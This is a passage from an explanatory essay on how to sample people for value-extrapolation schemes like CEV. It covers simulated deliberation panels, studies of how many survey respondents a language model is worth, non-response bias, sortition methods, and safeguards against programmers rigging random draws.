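Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a four-step process for settling questions about values on which reasonable people disagree even when they have the same information, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion. Panels of real people could write general principles but could not judge millions of individual cases, since a million panels at $200,000 each would cost $200 billion.

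1. Collect questions that involve values, starting with ones that chatbots already face.
2. Hire people with varied backgrounds to deliberate on them, with AI assistants to look up facts, and record what they say and decide. Each person also writes a page or two about their upbringing, politics, moral convictions and formative experiences.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given that person's description of their background.
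4. For a new question, let copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate, then combine their views by compromise or by a vote.

He imagined a button next to each chatbot answer that anyone who objected could press to start such a simulated panel. The aim was to approximate human decisions using few resources, and people would still make the important ones.

Leike doesn't specify how many people would be recorded in the second step of the proposal or how many would be simulated in the fourth. The number recorded probably matters more. If the model learns how humans deliberate from 500 people, simulating a million will mostly reproduce what those 500 were like. Leike acknowledges that the people recorded would have far more influence on the outcome than anyone else. The model's earlier training text also contains information about other people, so the effective sample could be larger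 than 500, but he points out that not everyone likes to post their opinions online.

He also wants to rerun each deliberation with participants from different backgrounds to see how much the decision depends on the panel's composition. This would reveal sampling error, but every rerun would use the same model, so comparing simulated decisions with those of real panels would be a better test for shared error. He suggests this comparison too, and considers it the most relevant measure of success and the most expensive.

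Leike describes the proposal as a concrete step towards CEV, but a limited one because it represents what people value now. He did not know how to make simulated people wiser without changing their values, since education tends to change people's values.

### How many people a model is worth

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) measures the effective sample size directly. In its example, the true average answer is 0.4 and the model's is 0.6. A range calculated from six simulated answers is wide enough to include 0.4. By about 18 answers, the range is too narrow to include 0.4, and more answers only narrow it further around 0.6.

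Their method needs a set of similar questions with known human answers. For each question, it calculates a range from the first k simulated answers and checks whether the human average lies inside. It then picks the largest k for which the share of ranges that miss stays within a chosen limit, both at that k and at every smaller one. The ranges are wider than usual by a set factor, which the method divides out at the end to get the effective sample size.

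The model is like a call centre with a fixed staff of real people drawn at random from the population. Each query reaches one of them, so a million queries would estimate the staff's average very precisely without adding information about anyone else. If the staff numbers 58, the model is as informative about the population as a sample of 58 people.

That was the figure for GPT-4o, the best of eight models on 385 opinion questions from American surveys. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, every model was worth about 20 people or fewer. These models are now old, and the figures mainly show how much a model's worth can vary by subject.

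### Simulating particular people

The most detailed test of current models gives them much more information about each person than age and sex. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, since updated with newer models) reports a study of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. Participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments, then repeated these measures two weeks later. The researchers then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to answer as each person would, without showing it the answers it had to predict.

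| Source of the prediction | Correct on 150 survey questions |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting someone's answers from their demographics was hardly better than guessing the most popular answer. With the interview and survey answers, the simulation matched people's answers 92% as often as people matched their own when asked again. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the interview-based agents had reached 85%. A smaller model that the researchers trained on other participants' answers to the same questions did better still, predicting 75.2% of answers correctly. None of this helped with the economic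 games, where the simulated players stayed closer than the real ones to the choices that earned the most money.

A panel's verdict depends more on whether its members' errors cancel than on how accurate each member is, and Park and colleagues found that many of the errors do not cancel. For the best of the Claude simulations, the average answer to a question was off by 0.16 standard deviations. By this rough measure, 1,052 detailed simulations were as accurate as a random sample of about 25 real people would be on average. The simulations from demographics alone were off by 0.31 standard deviations, which is about as accurate as a sample of seven people.

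The few results on population averages vary widely. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* reports that when Claude Opus 5.5 simulated opinion surveys after seeing a few examples, about 6% of its answers would have to move to another option to match the real results. For an evenly split yes-or-no question, that is the typical error of a random sample of about 43 people. On new questions, 3% of the answers would have to move, which is equivalent to a sample of about 145 people.

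*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. Its 640 simulated Koreans, each with a written life story, chose between two positions on eight policy questions. The model, GPT-6-sol, missed the national figures by 31 points on average, slightly worse than the error of about 28 points expected from two randomly chosen Koreans. The error was no smaller with the original survey's wording and answer options. The life stories were invented and the model saw no examples of real answers, which may explain much of the contrast with the European study.

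Accuracy on familiar questions may also not carry over well to others. Morris, Leff and Enns found in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that simulated respondents came within about two points of real polls on the American president's approval and on voting intentions, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They published this for a company that sells surveys of real people, so they had an interest in the result. Aaron Smith of the non-profit Pew Research Center likewise found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) that simulated versions of real people estimate public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults.

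### Too little variety

Simulated people also tend to be too alike. An early test by Bisbee and colleagues, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, found that ChatGPT's answers had averages close to a real survey's but varied too little. The problem remains in current models. In Jang and colleagues' study, two simulated Koreans of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. Nearly all 640 simulated Koreans preferred promoting flexible work to raising parental leave benefits, but only 61% of real Koreans did.

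Training models to be helpful and inoffensive may be one reason their simulated participants lose variety. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which simulated people from 12 countries, calls this effect "consensus collapse".

In Park and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 70% of the real one when the simulations used demographics alone and 87% when they used interviews and surveys. The required sample size grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a planner who estimated σ² from the interview and survey simulations would choose a panel about a quarter too small. A planner who used the demographic simulations would choose a panel half as large as it should be.

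Pew's companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), found that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal. If 5% of humanity would object to a plan but the model gives the majority's answer for nearly all of them, a panel of a million may be unanimous. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.0003% on dissent, because it assumes that any dissenter who is drawn will dissent. For a procedure like CEV, which acts only where agreement is wide, a model that exaggerates agreement is more dangerous than one that adds random noise.

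### Simulated groups compared with real ones

Simulated participants who match people's opinions before a discussion may not match how those opinions change. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) simulated the participants of America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 American voters. After the event, the real participants were 0.21 points less hostile towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulated participants read balanced briefings and answered the same questions. Their hostility fell by 1.0 to 1.4 points with three models, hardly changed with a fourth, and rose by half a point with GPT-5.1.

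The comparison is not exactly like for like, because the real voters had also met and talked. The result of a further experiment is harder to explain away. When the researchers replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess, hostility still fell by 0.75 points in both models they tested, over three times the change among real people who had discussed politics.

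All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Jang and colleagues tested more recent ones against a real deliberation, a 2017 poll on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. For each of six models, they simulated 498 participants using real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The participants read summaries of both sides' arguments before debating for three rounds in groups of six. The table shows what percentage of those who took a side favoured resuming construction.

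| Stage | Real panel | Average of six models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0 | 54.8 | 28.7 and 89.0 |
| After information | 59.3 | 45.5 | 34.0 and 63.3 |
| After discussion | 59.2 | 41.5 | 30.6 and 49.1 |

At the start the models' estimates differed widely, but their errors went in both directions and nearly cancelled in the average. By the end the estimates were closer together, and all six showed a majority against the reactors. Treating them as six independent estimates gives 41.5%, plus or minus 7 points, which excludes the real result by a wide margin. Using several models removes the errors peculiar to each, but models trained on similar text in similar ways can also share an error. Lack of information about the outcome does not explain the shared error, since all six models had information about what the real panel had recommended.

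Three short simulated rounds leave out much of the real event, which lasted three days and included experts and moderators. A more basic fault is that much of the apparent persuasion didn't depend on hearing from other participants. When the same simulated participants spoke without seeing anyone else's contributions, they ended up at most 9 points from where the debates had ended. In separate tests on other policy questions, five of the six models finished in nearly the same place with or without other participants.

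Small choices by the programmer also had large effects. A one-line reminder of their starting position made participants change sides much less often. An opposing argument converted 81% to 93% of participants when it was labelled as something they had said, and far fewer when it came from another participant. If a simulation underestimates how much people influence each other, rerunning it from a saved state measures the model's τ², which may be much smaller than the τ² of real groups.

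Simulated discussion may still help find rare arguments that a small panel can miss. Jang and colleagues' simulated participants nearly doubled their number of distinct reasons during the debates. The researchers suggest using such debates to bring up arguments for people to consider, though they had no data to test whether the arguments reflect real people's perspectives.

### Correcting a simulation with real people

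A small human sample can remove the shared error on any question that real people can answer. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* cites a study from 2026 in which purely simulated data had biases of 24% to 86%, which the researchers had to correct with human data. One method is **prediction-powered inference**, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and co-authors introduced in 2023. In the earlier example, where the true share is 60% and the model's is 66%, it works like this:

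1. Simulate a million randomly chosen people. The simulation says that 66% would answer yes.
2. Draw 400 real people at random and ask them. By chance, only 57% say yes.
3. Simulate the same 400 people. The model predicts that 63% of them would say yes, which is 6 points too many.
4. Subtract the 6 points from the result for the million people, which leaves 60%.

The estimate from the human sample alone was three points too low because the sample by chance included too many people inclined to say no. The simulation shows the same skew, since it predicts fewer yes answers for these 400 people than for the million. Comparing the 400 people's real answers with the model's predictions for them shows the model's bias.

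The estimate is right on average however bad the model is, but its precision depends on how well the model predicts individuals. Suppose the model is wrong about 40 of the 400 people, predicting yes for 32 who say no and no for 8 who say yes. The difference between real and predicted answers then has a variance of 0.096, compared with 0.24 for the real answers. The standard error falls from 2.4 points to 1.6, so the 400 people give about the same precision as 1,000 would without the model.

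If the model were wrong about 27% of the people, roughly the error rate of Park and colleagues' best Claude simulation, the variance would be 0.27 and the correction would make the estimate less precise. The comparison is loose because many of their questions had more than two answers. A refined version avoids this problem by giving the simulated answers less weight. With the best weight, the variance is σ²(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between real and simulated answers. For r = 0.6, 400 people give an estimate as precise as 625 would without the simulated answers.

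These gains are useful but modest, and simulating a billion people instead of a million would add almost nothing. The 400 must also be a random sample, which is hard to get when people can refuse. They would probably include nobody from a minority that makes up one in 10,000 people, in which case they could not reveal that the model simulates that minority inaccurately.

For joint deliberation, the AI has to compare whole panels. It simulates each real panel with the same members and averages the differences between the real and simulated verdicts. Each real verdict contains some run variance that no simulation can predict. If τ is 5 points, 25 real panels leave a standard error of at least one point, and at $200,000 each they would cost $5 million. The resulting correction would apply only to the question those panels discussed.

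Huang and colleagues' method uses human answers to earlier questions, so it doesn't need human answers to each new one. But it assumes that the new question is like a random draw from the same collection as the earlier ones.

### No real answers to check against

Both methods need some real answers, but there are none for reflected values because nobody has ever completed idealized deliberation. In the third step above, the AI would have nothing to compare its predictions with. A question about what someone would value after fifty years of growth is not a random draw from a collection of questions about what people think today.

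Even perfect predictions of today's opinions would be weak evidence that a model can simulate idealized deliberation, because deliberation is supposed to change people's minds, and a model can predict what people think now without knowing what would change it. Averaged over the six models, the simulations of the South Korean poll missed the starting opinion by about 2 points and the final one by about 18. In the surveys of security professionals, the models' answers also hardly varied with the survey year, which is a bad sign for predicting change over decades.

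Researchers can compare a simulation with real people after a weekend or a year of deliberation, but an error may still be too small to detect by then. If each simulated year pushes everyone 0.2 points too far in the same direction, the bias reaches 10 points after fifty years. Detecting it after one year would require a margin of error below 0.2 points, which takes about 240,000 real people. To predict the bias at fifty years, researchers would also have to assume that the error keeps growing at the same rate.

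Another check is to show people their simulated conclusions, with the reasons, and ask whether they agree. Leike similarly proposes that participants rate how well the model represents them. This could catch crude mistakes, such as a simulated pacifist who comes to support war for no good reason. It works less well as Yudkowsky's *distance* grows, because people may not be able to tell whether a conclusion that is very hard to explain to them is wrong or just beyond their current understanding. A persuasive model could also convince people to accept its errors.

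Leike's simulated panels can include people who may not exist, such as an Asian transgender man born in Sweden in the 1950s who likes Greg Egan's science fiction. But Leike says the results can be checked only for backgrounds that belong to real people who could deliberate themselves. This means they can't be checked for anyone's future self after idealized deliberation, because no such person exists yet. Leike's solution is to wait until people have changed their minds and then record those people again. That keeps the model tied to real answers, but moral progress then happens no faster than it does among living people, and the AI no longer extrapolates anything.

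## A random draw or all of humanity

Nobody has a list of all eight billion people from which a computer could draw 1,000 names. Even with such a list, organizers would fail to find some of the people they drew, and others would refuse. Including all of humanity would remove the sampling error, but organizers would then have to find and persuade everybody instead of 1,000 people. An AI that builds its models from existing records doesn't need anyone to accept an invitation, but it will have the least information about people who leave few records.

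### Who takes part

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error that arises when participants differ from everyone else. Let R be 1 for each member of the population who takes part and 0 for the rest, and let f be the share who take part. The participants' average answer differs from the population's by the covariance between R and the answers, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so

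error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between taking part and the answer, and is unrelated to the earlier ρ for people in the same group. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the participants came to take part, provided their recorded answers are correct.

In a fair lottery, ρ is zero on average and its typical size is about 1/√N, or 0.000011 for humanity. Putting that size into the formula gives the usual σ/√n with the finite population correction. If the subset isn't chosen by lottery, ρ can be larger.

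Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large academic survey, the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. Suppose 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, had responded with that correlation. If voters were evenly split, 95 of every 10,000 Trump supporters would have responded, compared with 105 of every 10,000 other voters. The estimate of Trump's support would be 2.5 points too low, which is the typical error of a random sample of about 400 people. The usual 95% margin of error would be only 0.06 points, and the true figure would be about 76 standard errors from the estimate.

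The effective sample size here is f/((1 − f)ρ²). This equals σ²/b², the limit from the previous section, because a bias b has the same effect whether it comes from a model or from who volunteers. If half the electorate, about 115 million people, responded and ρ were 0.05, the effective sample size would again be about 400.

Meng also derives a "Law of Large Populations": if ρ stays the same, the error relative to that of a random sample of the same size grows with √N. But ρ need not stay the same as the population grows. For a panel of 100 from all of humanity and an evenly split question, ρ cannot exceed about 0.0001, even if every member gives the same answer. Response rates are easier to reason about. If people who would say yes are 10% likelier to accept an invitation than people who would say no, an even split looks like 52.4% yes, whether the panel is drawn from a town or from the whole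 planet.

Matching participants to the population on known traits does not reliably fix this. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis for 2024 with a survey of 60,000 Americans whom the pollsters had matched to the adult population on traits such as gender and race. Among confirmed voters, the correlation for Trump was still −0.0030. The 4,222 respondents in Texas were worth about 19 randomly chosen people, and those in Wyoming, of whom there were only 88, were worth 17. (These two figures include people who did not vote, but the typical error for Trump was about as large among confirmed voters.)

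Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because R is 1 for everyone in it. After an election, researchers can calculate it using the official result. Chooi used the correlation from 2016 to correct the 2024 survey, which reduced the typical error in a state from 13 points to 5. The method worked because the bias had hardly changed in eight years. Nobody can calculate ρ this way for reflected values, because there has never been an official result for them.

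*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an application of Meng's method to surveys about COVID-19 vaccination, argues that the method covers only errors in who responds and does not show whether a survey can track trends. This matters for extrapolation because, if a panel always overstates support by six points, the AI can still measure how support changes between 10 and 100 years of reflection. The six points cancel when one result is subtracted from the other.

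Including nearly everyone does limit the bias that missing people can cause. This bias equals the share of people missing times the gap between the average answers of participants and of those missing. If 99% of humanity took part, the estimated share of people who hold a view could be off by at most one percentage point, whatever the missing 80 million people thought.

But organizers can try much harder to reach each person in a small sample. Suppose a count of humanity misses one person in ten, and the missing people would say yes 20 percentage points less often than the rest. The count is then two points too high. A random sample of 625 people also has a typical error of about two points if all 625 take part, and organizers could afford to send someone to each of their doors.

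### What quotas can repair

Organizers can reduce sampling error by *stratification*, which means dividing the population into groups and giving each group its proportional number of seats. Suppose 80% of people in one half of the world would say yes, and 40% in the other half. In a plain lottery, σ² is 0.24. With stratification, only differences within each half contribute, so the variance per person falls to 0.20, the average of 0.16 and 0.24. A stratified panel of 1,000 is then as accurate as a plain one of 1,200. If the two halves would say yes equally often, stratification doesn't reduce the error.

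Stratifying the draw also carries almost no risk. *No Stratification Without Representation* (Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia, 2020) shows that everyone can keep an equal chance of selection, so every group still gets its fair share of seats on average, including groups that nobody thought of. If the members of such a group are concentrated in a few strata, its number of seats varies much less than in a plain lottery.

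For idealized deliberation, the gain depends on how well present traits predict reflected values. In an experiment with a pool of 1,151 British people, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026, *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*) found that panels with demographic quotas matched the pool's concern about climate change no better than plain random panels did. Adding quotas for party support hardly helped, while a quota for climate concern itself helped a lot. If age, education and party are poor predictors of an opinion people hold today, they may be even worse predictors of what people would value after decades of reflection. A quota for reflected values would require extrapolating everyone first, as Fair Greedy Capture does.

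Quotas are also used to correct for who volunteers. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which organizers send out thousands of invitations and the people who accept form a pool. A lottery then picks from the pool a panel that meets quotas for traits such as age, education and political opinion.

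Suppose half of humanity finished secondary school. In that half, 10% accept an invitation to deliberate and 70% would answer yes to the question. In the other half, 2% accept and 50% would answer yes. Across all of humanity, 60% would answer yes, but among the volunteers 67% would. Giving each half an equal number of seats restores the 60%, as long as the volunteers are typical of their half.

Suppose that in both halves, people who would say yes are 20% more likely to volunteer than the rest. With the same quotas, the panel's average is 64%, and adding members does not remove the extra four points. However large the panel is, it is no more accurate than a random sample of about 140 people. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that gives everybody a nearly equal chance of ending up on the panel by favouring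 volunteers from groups that rarely accept invitations. The method works to the extent that the organizers know each person's chance of accepting, which they can estimate only from traits they have recorded.

*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) warns that the effective sample size statisticians often report after giving some respondents more weight than others can be misleading. This older measure reflects the extra variance from unequal weights but leaves out any selection bias that remains, so it can be in the thousands when Meng's measure is below 100.

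People also drop out after the lottery has picked them. In data from 25 American and Canadian assemblies, Assos and colleagues found especially high dropout rates among young people, racial minorities, indigenous people, and people with little education or insecure housing. Their algorithm uses past dropouts to estimate who will leave, then chooses substitutes likely to restore the quotas. In *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025) plan for cases in which those estimates are wrong or many people drop out together, such as in bad weather. These methods restore the numbers only for recorded traits. If a young parent drops out because childcare fell through and a young student takes the seat, the panel still meets its age quota but has one fewer parent.

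Correcting the pool also conflicts with giving all volunteers the same chance of selection. Gambhir and colleagues measured the trade-off with data from six Australian assemblies. Letting the chances vary freely, instead of keeping them nearly equal, reduced the largest shortfall or excess in any group by 30% to 80% of that group's quota.

The Global Assembly of 2021, which discussed the climate crisis, tried to do this for the whole world with 100 members. Its organizers picked places by a lottery weighted by population, and local organizations recruited several candidates near each place. A second lottery then chose members from these candidates so that the group resembled humanity in traits such as gender, age and education. The first lottery required only a map of where people live, so the organizers did not need a list of everyone's names, which does not exist. But recruiters still chose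 whom to approach, and those people could decline.

On an evenly split question, an assembly of 100 members has a sampling error of five percentage points. If people on one side were 20% more likely to join, the bias would be 4.5 points and the total error about 6.8. Expanding the assembly to 10,000 members would reduce the total error only to 4.6 points. As such an assembly grows, better recruitment soon reduces the error more than adding members does.

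### Who belongs to the population

Using all of humanity instead of a sample also requires deciding who is included. Yudkowsky would start with the people alive today and let their extrapolated majority decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. Arbital gives a similar answer for other mammals and for the dead. If most living people would want to include them after reflection, the process will do so anyway, whereas programmers who included them from the start might build in a mistake. Living people can also object to being excluded, which the dead can't do. Young children and isolated tribes have no power to object either, but Arbital includes them because ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead.

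A commenter on Arbital doubts that this choice is as natural as it looks. People could also argue for counting everyone who has ever lived, every creature that an AI can extrapolate, or future generations. Rich people might prefer weighting people by their present influence.

Others object that luck decides who is alive on a given day. Someone who died last week, or who would have been born if their parents had met, seems no less human than the people who happen to exist. Counting only the living also gives people a reason to kill opponents or prolong the lives of allies before the count. Using a past date would remove that motive, but luck would still decide who counts. One suggestion is to run the extrapolation twice, first to determine which actual and possible people the living would, on reflection, include in humanity, and then to extrapolate the values of that whole class.

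On that view, living humanity is a sample, so even a full count has sampling error. The eight billion people alive are not independent draws from the wider class, because they all grew up in the same history. If they were independent, the error would be at most 0.0006 percentage points. Suppose the average answer varies between possible histories with a standard deviation of five points. A full count of the living would then typically be five points off, about as accurate as a sample of 100 people from 100 separate histories. A random panel of 1,067 living people would be only slightly worse, at 5.2 points off. Reducing the five-point error would require simulating people from other histories, and nobody could check those simulations against real people.

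A sample of the living can be biased if the target population includes the dead. Roughly 100 billion people have died. If 60% of the living would say yes after reflection but only 40% of the dead would, the answer for everyone who has ever lived is about 41%. A larger sample of the living would not correct this, since even counting all eight billion would give 60%. The planner has to decide whether the target is the living or everyone who has ever lived.

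### What another person is worth

Suppose the expected loss from sampling error is A/n, where A is the loss with a panel of one. This fits cases in which the harm grows with the square of the error, since the variance of the average is σ²/n. If each person costs c to recruit or model, the total is A/n + cn. One more person saves about A/n² and costs c. The total is lowest when these are equal, at

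n = √(A/c).

If c is $1,000 and A is $10 billion, the best panel has about 3,200 people. If the stakes are 100 times as high, the best panel is only ten times as large, or about 32,000 people.

A full count is worth its cost only if A/c is at least N², which for humanity is 6.4 × 10<sup>19</sup>. A would have to be hundreds of millions of times the world's annual economic output at $1,000 a person, but only several thousand times that output at one cent a person. Someone who expects an AI to settle the future of many galaxies could defend the lower figure, so a full count might be reasonable if extrapolation is cheap and accurate.

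The planner does not need to know A precisely. If the estimate of A is off by a factor of four, the panel will be twice or half the best size, which raises the total by only 25%.

Different kinds of loss give different rules. The next table shows how the best panel grows when the stakes become 100 times as high.

| How expected loss falls with n | Effect on the best panel size |
|---|---|
| As 1/n | 10 times as many people |
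| As 1/√n (harm proportional to the error) | 22 times as many |
| As 1/n<sup>1/5</sup> (the slow case from the first section, with squared error) | 46 times as many |
| Exponentially (two options, 10-point margin) | about 920 more people |

In the last row, the only loss comes from picking the wrong option, and the calculation uses Hoeffding's bound on the chance of doing so. Higher stakes therefore justify adding far more people when the AI must learn something complicated than when it must choose between two options with a clear margin.

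Bias and run variance are not in the formula for n because adding people to one panel is assumed not to reduce them. They still affect whether to spend the money on people at all. Suppose panels deliberate together, and each panel costs C to start plus c per member. For a given budget, panels of √(Cσ²/(cτ²)) people then give the most precise average. If σ = 20 points, τ = 5 points and starting a panel costs as much as 25 members, each panel should have 20 people, and any further money should go into more panels. This assumes that small panels reach the same typical verdict as large ones.

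### An equal chance or an equal say

A fair lottery gives everyone an equal chance of selection instead of the equal say they would have in a full count, but each person's average influence is the same. With 1,000 seats, each person has a one in eight million chance of getting a thousandth of the influence, which averages to one part in eight billion.

Even so, a lottery gives each person less chance of deciding the result. If everyone else is as likely to say yes as no, your answer has about a one in 112,000 chance of deciding a full count under majority rule. In the lottery, the chance is about one in 317 million, including your chance of being selected. When opinion is nearly balanced, the result depends mostly on who is drawn, and nobody's values affect the draw. The loss matters less when opinion is lopsided, because the panel and the full count then almost always agree.

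Lotteries for juries and town assemblies are repeated, so someone who misses out this year may serve later, but CEV might run only once. A defender of sampling can answer that CEV is only a starting procedure and the panel's first decision could be to include everyone in the next round, though this protects the people left out only if the panel chooses to do it.

Phlebas used the same point to defend a selected group of laureates, arguing that leaving people out of a starting procedure hardly matters compared with the joy and suffering at stake. Phlebas added that similar people would give a clearer result with less spread, and that the public would have little enthusiasm for a second attempt if the first scanned everyone on Earth and failed.

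Commenters replied that CEV is already based on what people would think if they were smarter, so choosing smart people adds little. If a smaller group were a useful shortcut, a competent AI could work that out. The argument about clearer results is also weak, because leaving out people who disagree makes the sample more coherent but not humanity as a whole. The worry about a failed first attempt is more serious, but it is as much a reason to use a random panel as a panel of laureates.

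Yudkowsky argues for including everyone by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are building an AI and sincerely fear making a mistake. They consider what they would advise an atheist American Jew in the same position to do. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, since he would ignore it. They would instead tell him to extrapolate the whole world, "being unable to advise me to include only Islam". Yudkowsky concludes that he should follow that advice too. If every careful project did so, rival groups would have less reason to fight over who builds the AI.

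Phlebas was unmoved, preferring that al-Qaeda use all of humanity but willing to judge laureates a better choice still. But al-Qaeda's programmers could say the same of their own scholars. A random panel passes Yudkowsky's test better than a chosen one, because no side can expect to gain from a fair draw. Once the names are known, though, the losing side has a grievance it would not have if everyone were counted.

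Neither method removes every motive to fight. The commenter on Arbital points out that equal weights would sharply reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, the people best placed to obstruct the project. If the aim is peace, giving each person enough influence to make cooperation worthwhile might be more natural. That would favour the powerful, which many others would consider unjust.

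### Redrawing until the right panel appears

Small panels are also easier to rig. To move the result by five points, someone would have to replace 50 members of a panel of 1,000, but 400 million people in a full count. Someone who can repeat the draw in secret might not need to replace anyone, because they can keep the panel they like best.

Suppose humanity is evenly split and a programmer picks the most favourable of several random panels. The table shows the average support in the chosen panel.

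| Draws to choose from | Panel of 100 | Panel of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 54% | 50.4% |
| 16 | 59% | 50.9% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 51.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 74% | 52.4% |

With simulated people, one programmer might be able to draw a million panels in an afternoon, keep the one they preferred, and truthfully claim that it came from a random draw. Doing this with living people would attract attention. Large panels limit how much this can skew the result, and including all of humanity leaves no draw to manipulate. This is a better argument for very large samples than the small gain in accuracy.

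Yudkowsky discusses a similar temptation. If a first design for CEV fails, the programmers may try another, but he calls it "gerrymandering" to flip through workable designs to find one that suits them. He would allow about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. Sixteen tries would be four bits. With small panels, the number of bits understates the danger. A side with 45% support wins an outright majority on about 13.5% of 100-person panels, so it would win at least one of three draws 35% of the time and at least one of sixteen 90% of the time.

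The remedy is to fix everything else first and then use randomness that nobody controls.

1. Publish the list of people, the selection program, the panel size, the question and the rule for combining answers.
2. Announce which future public event will supply the random numbers, such as a televised roll of dice.
3. After the event, run the program once and publish the result, so that anyone can repeat the calculation.

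The list must be fixed before the dice are rolled. Otherwise, the organizers could rearrange it until the program selected the people they wanted. Yudkowsky's thirteen dice have about 13 billion possible outcomes, just enough to pick one person from humanity. Selecting a panel of 1,000 takes many more dice, or a program that expands a short random number into a long one.

Quotas make a public draw harder, because the program has to find combinations of people that satisfy every quota. In *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia solve this by preparing a list of acceptable panels and picking one in a uniform lottery that the public can watch. With 1,000 panels numbered 000 to 999, for example, drawing three balls marked with digits would be enough to pick one. Anyone can check a volunteer's chance of selection by counting the panels that include that person.

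Volunteers can cheat as well. If people without a degree are five times as likely to be selected from the pool, graduates have a reason to hide their degrees. Gambhir and colleagues cite this kind of incentive as one reason to avoid very high or very low chances of selection. An AI that could read people's histories accurately would be harder to fool.

When the panel deliberates in a simulation, the public random numbers must also determine the chance details of the discussion, such as who speaks first. Otherwise, a programmer who cannot redraw the panel could rerun the discussion with the same people until they reached the desired verdict. Repeated runs are harmless if the organizers announce the number beforehand and use every result.

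Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and either allow it or stop the AI. If each refusal led to a new random draw, the judge could keep rejecting panels until one produced an outcome they liked. After a refusal, the programmers should therefore look for a fault in the method, and any new draw should count towards a limit they announced at the start.
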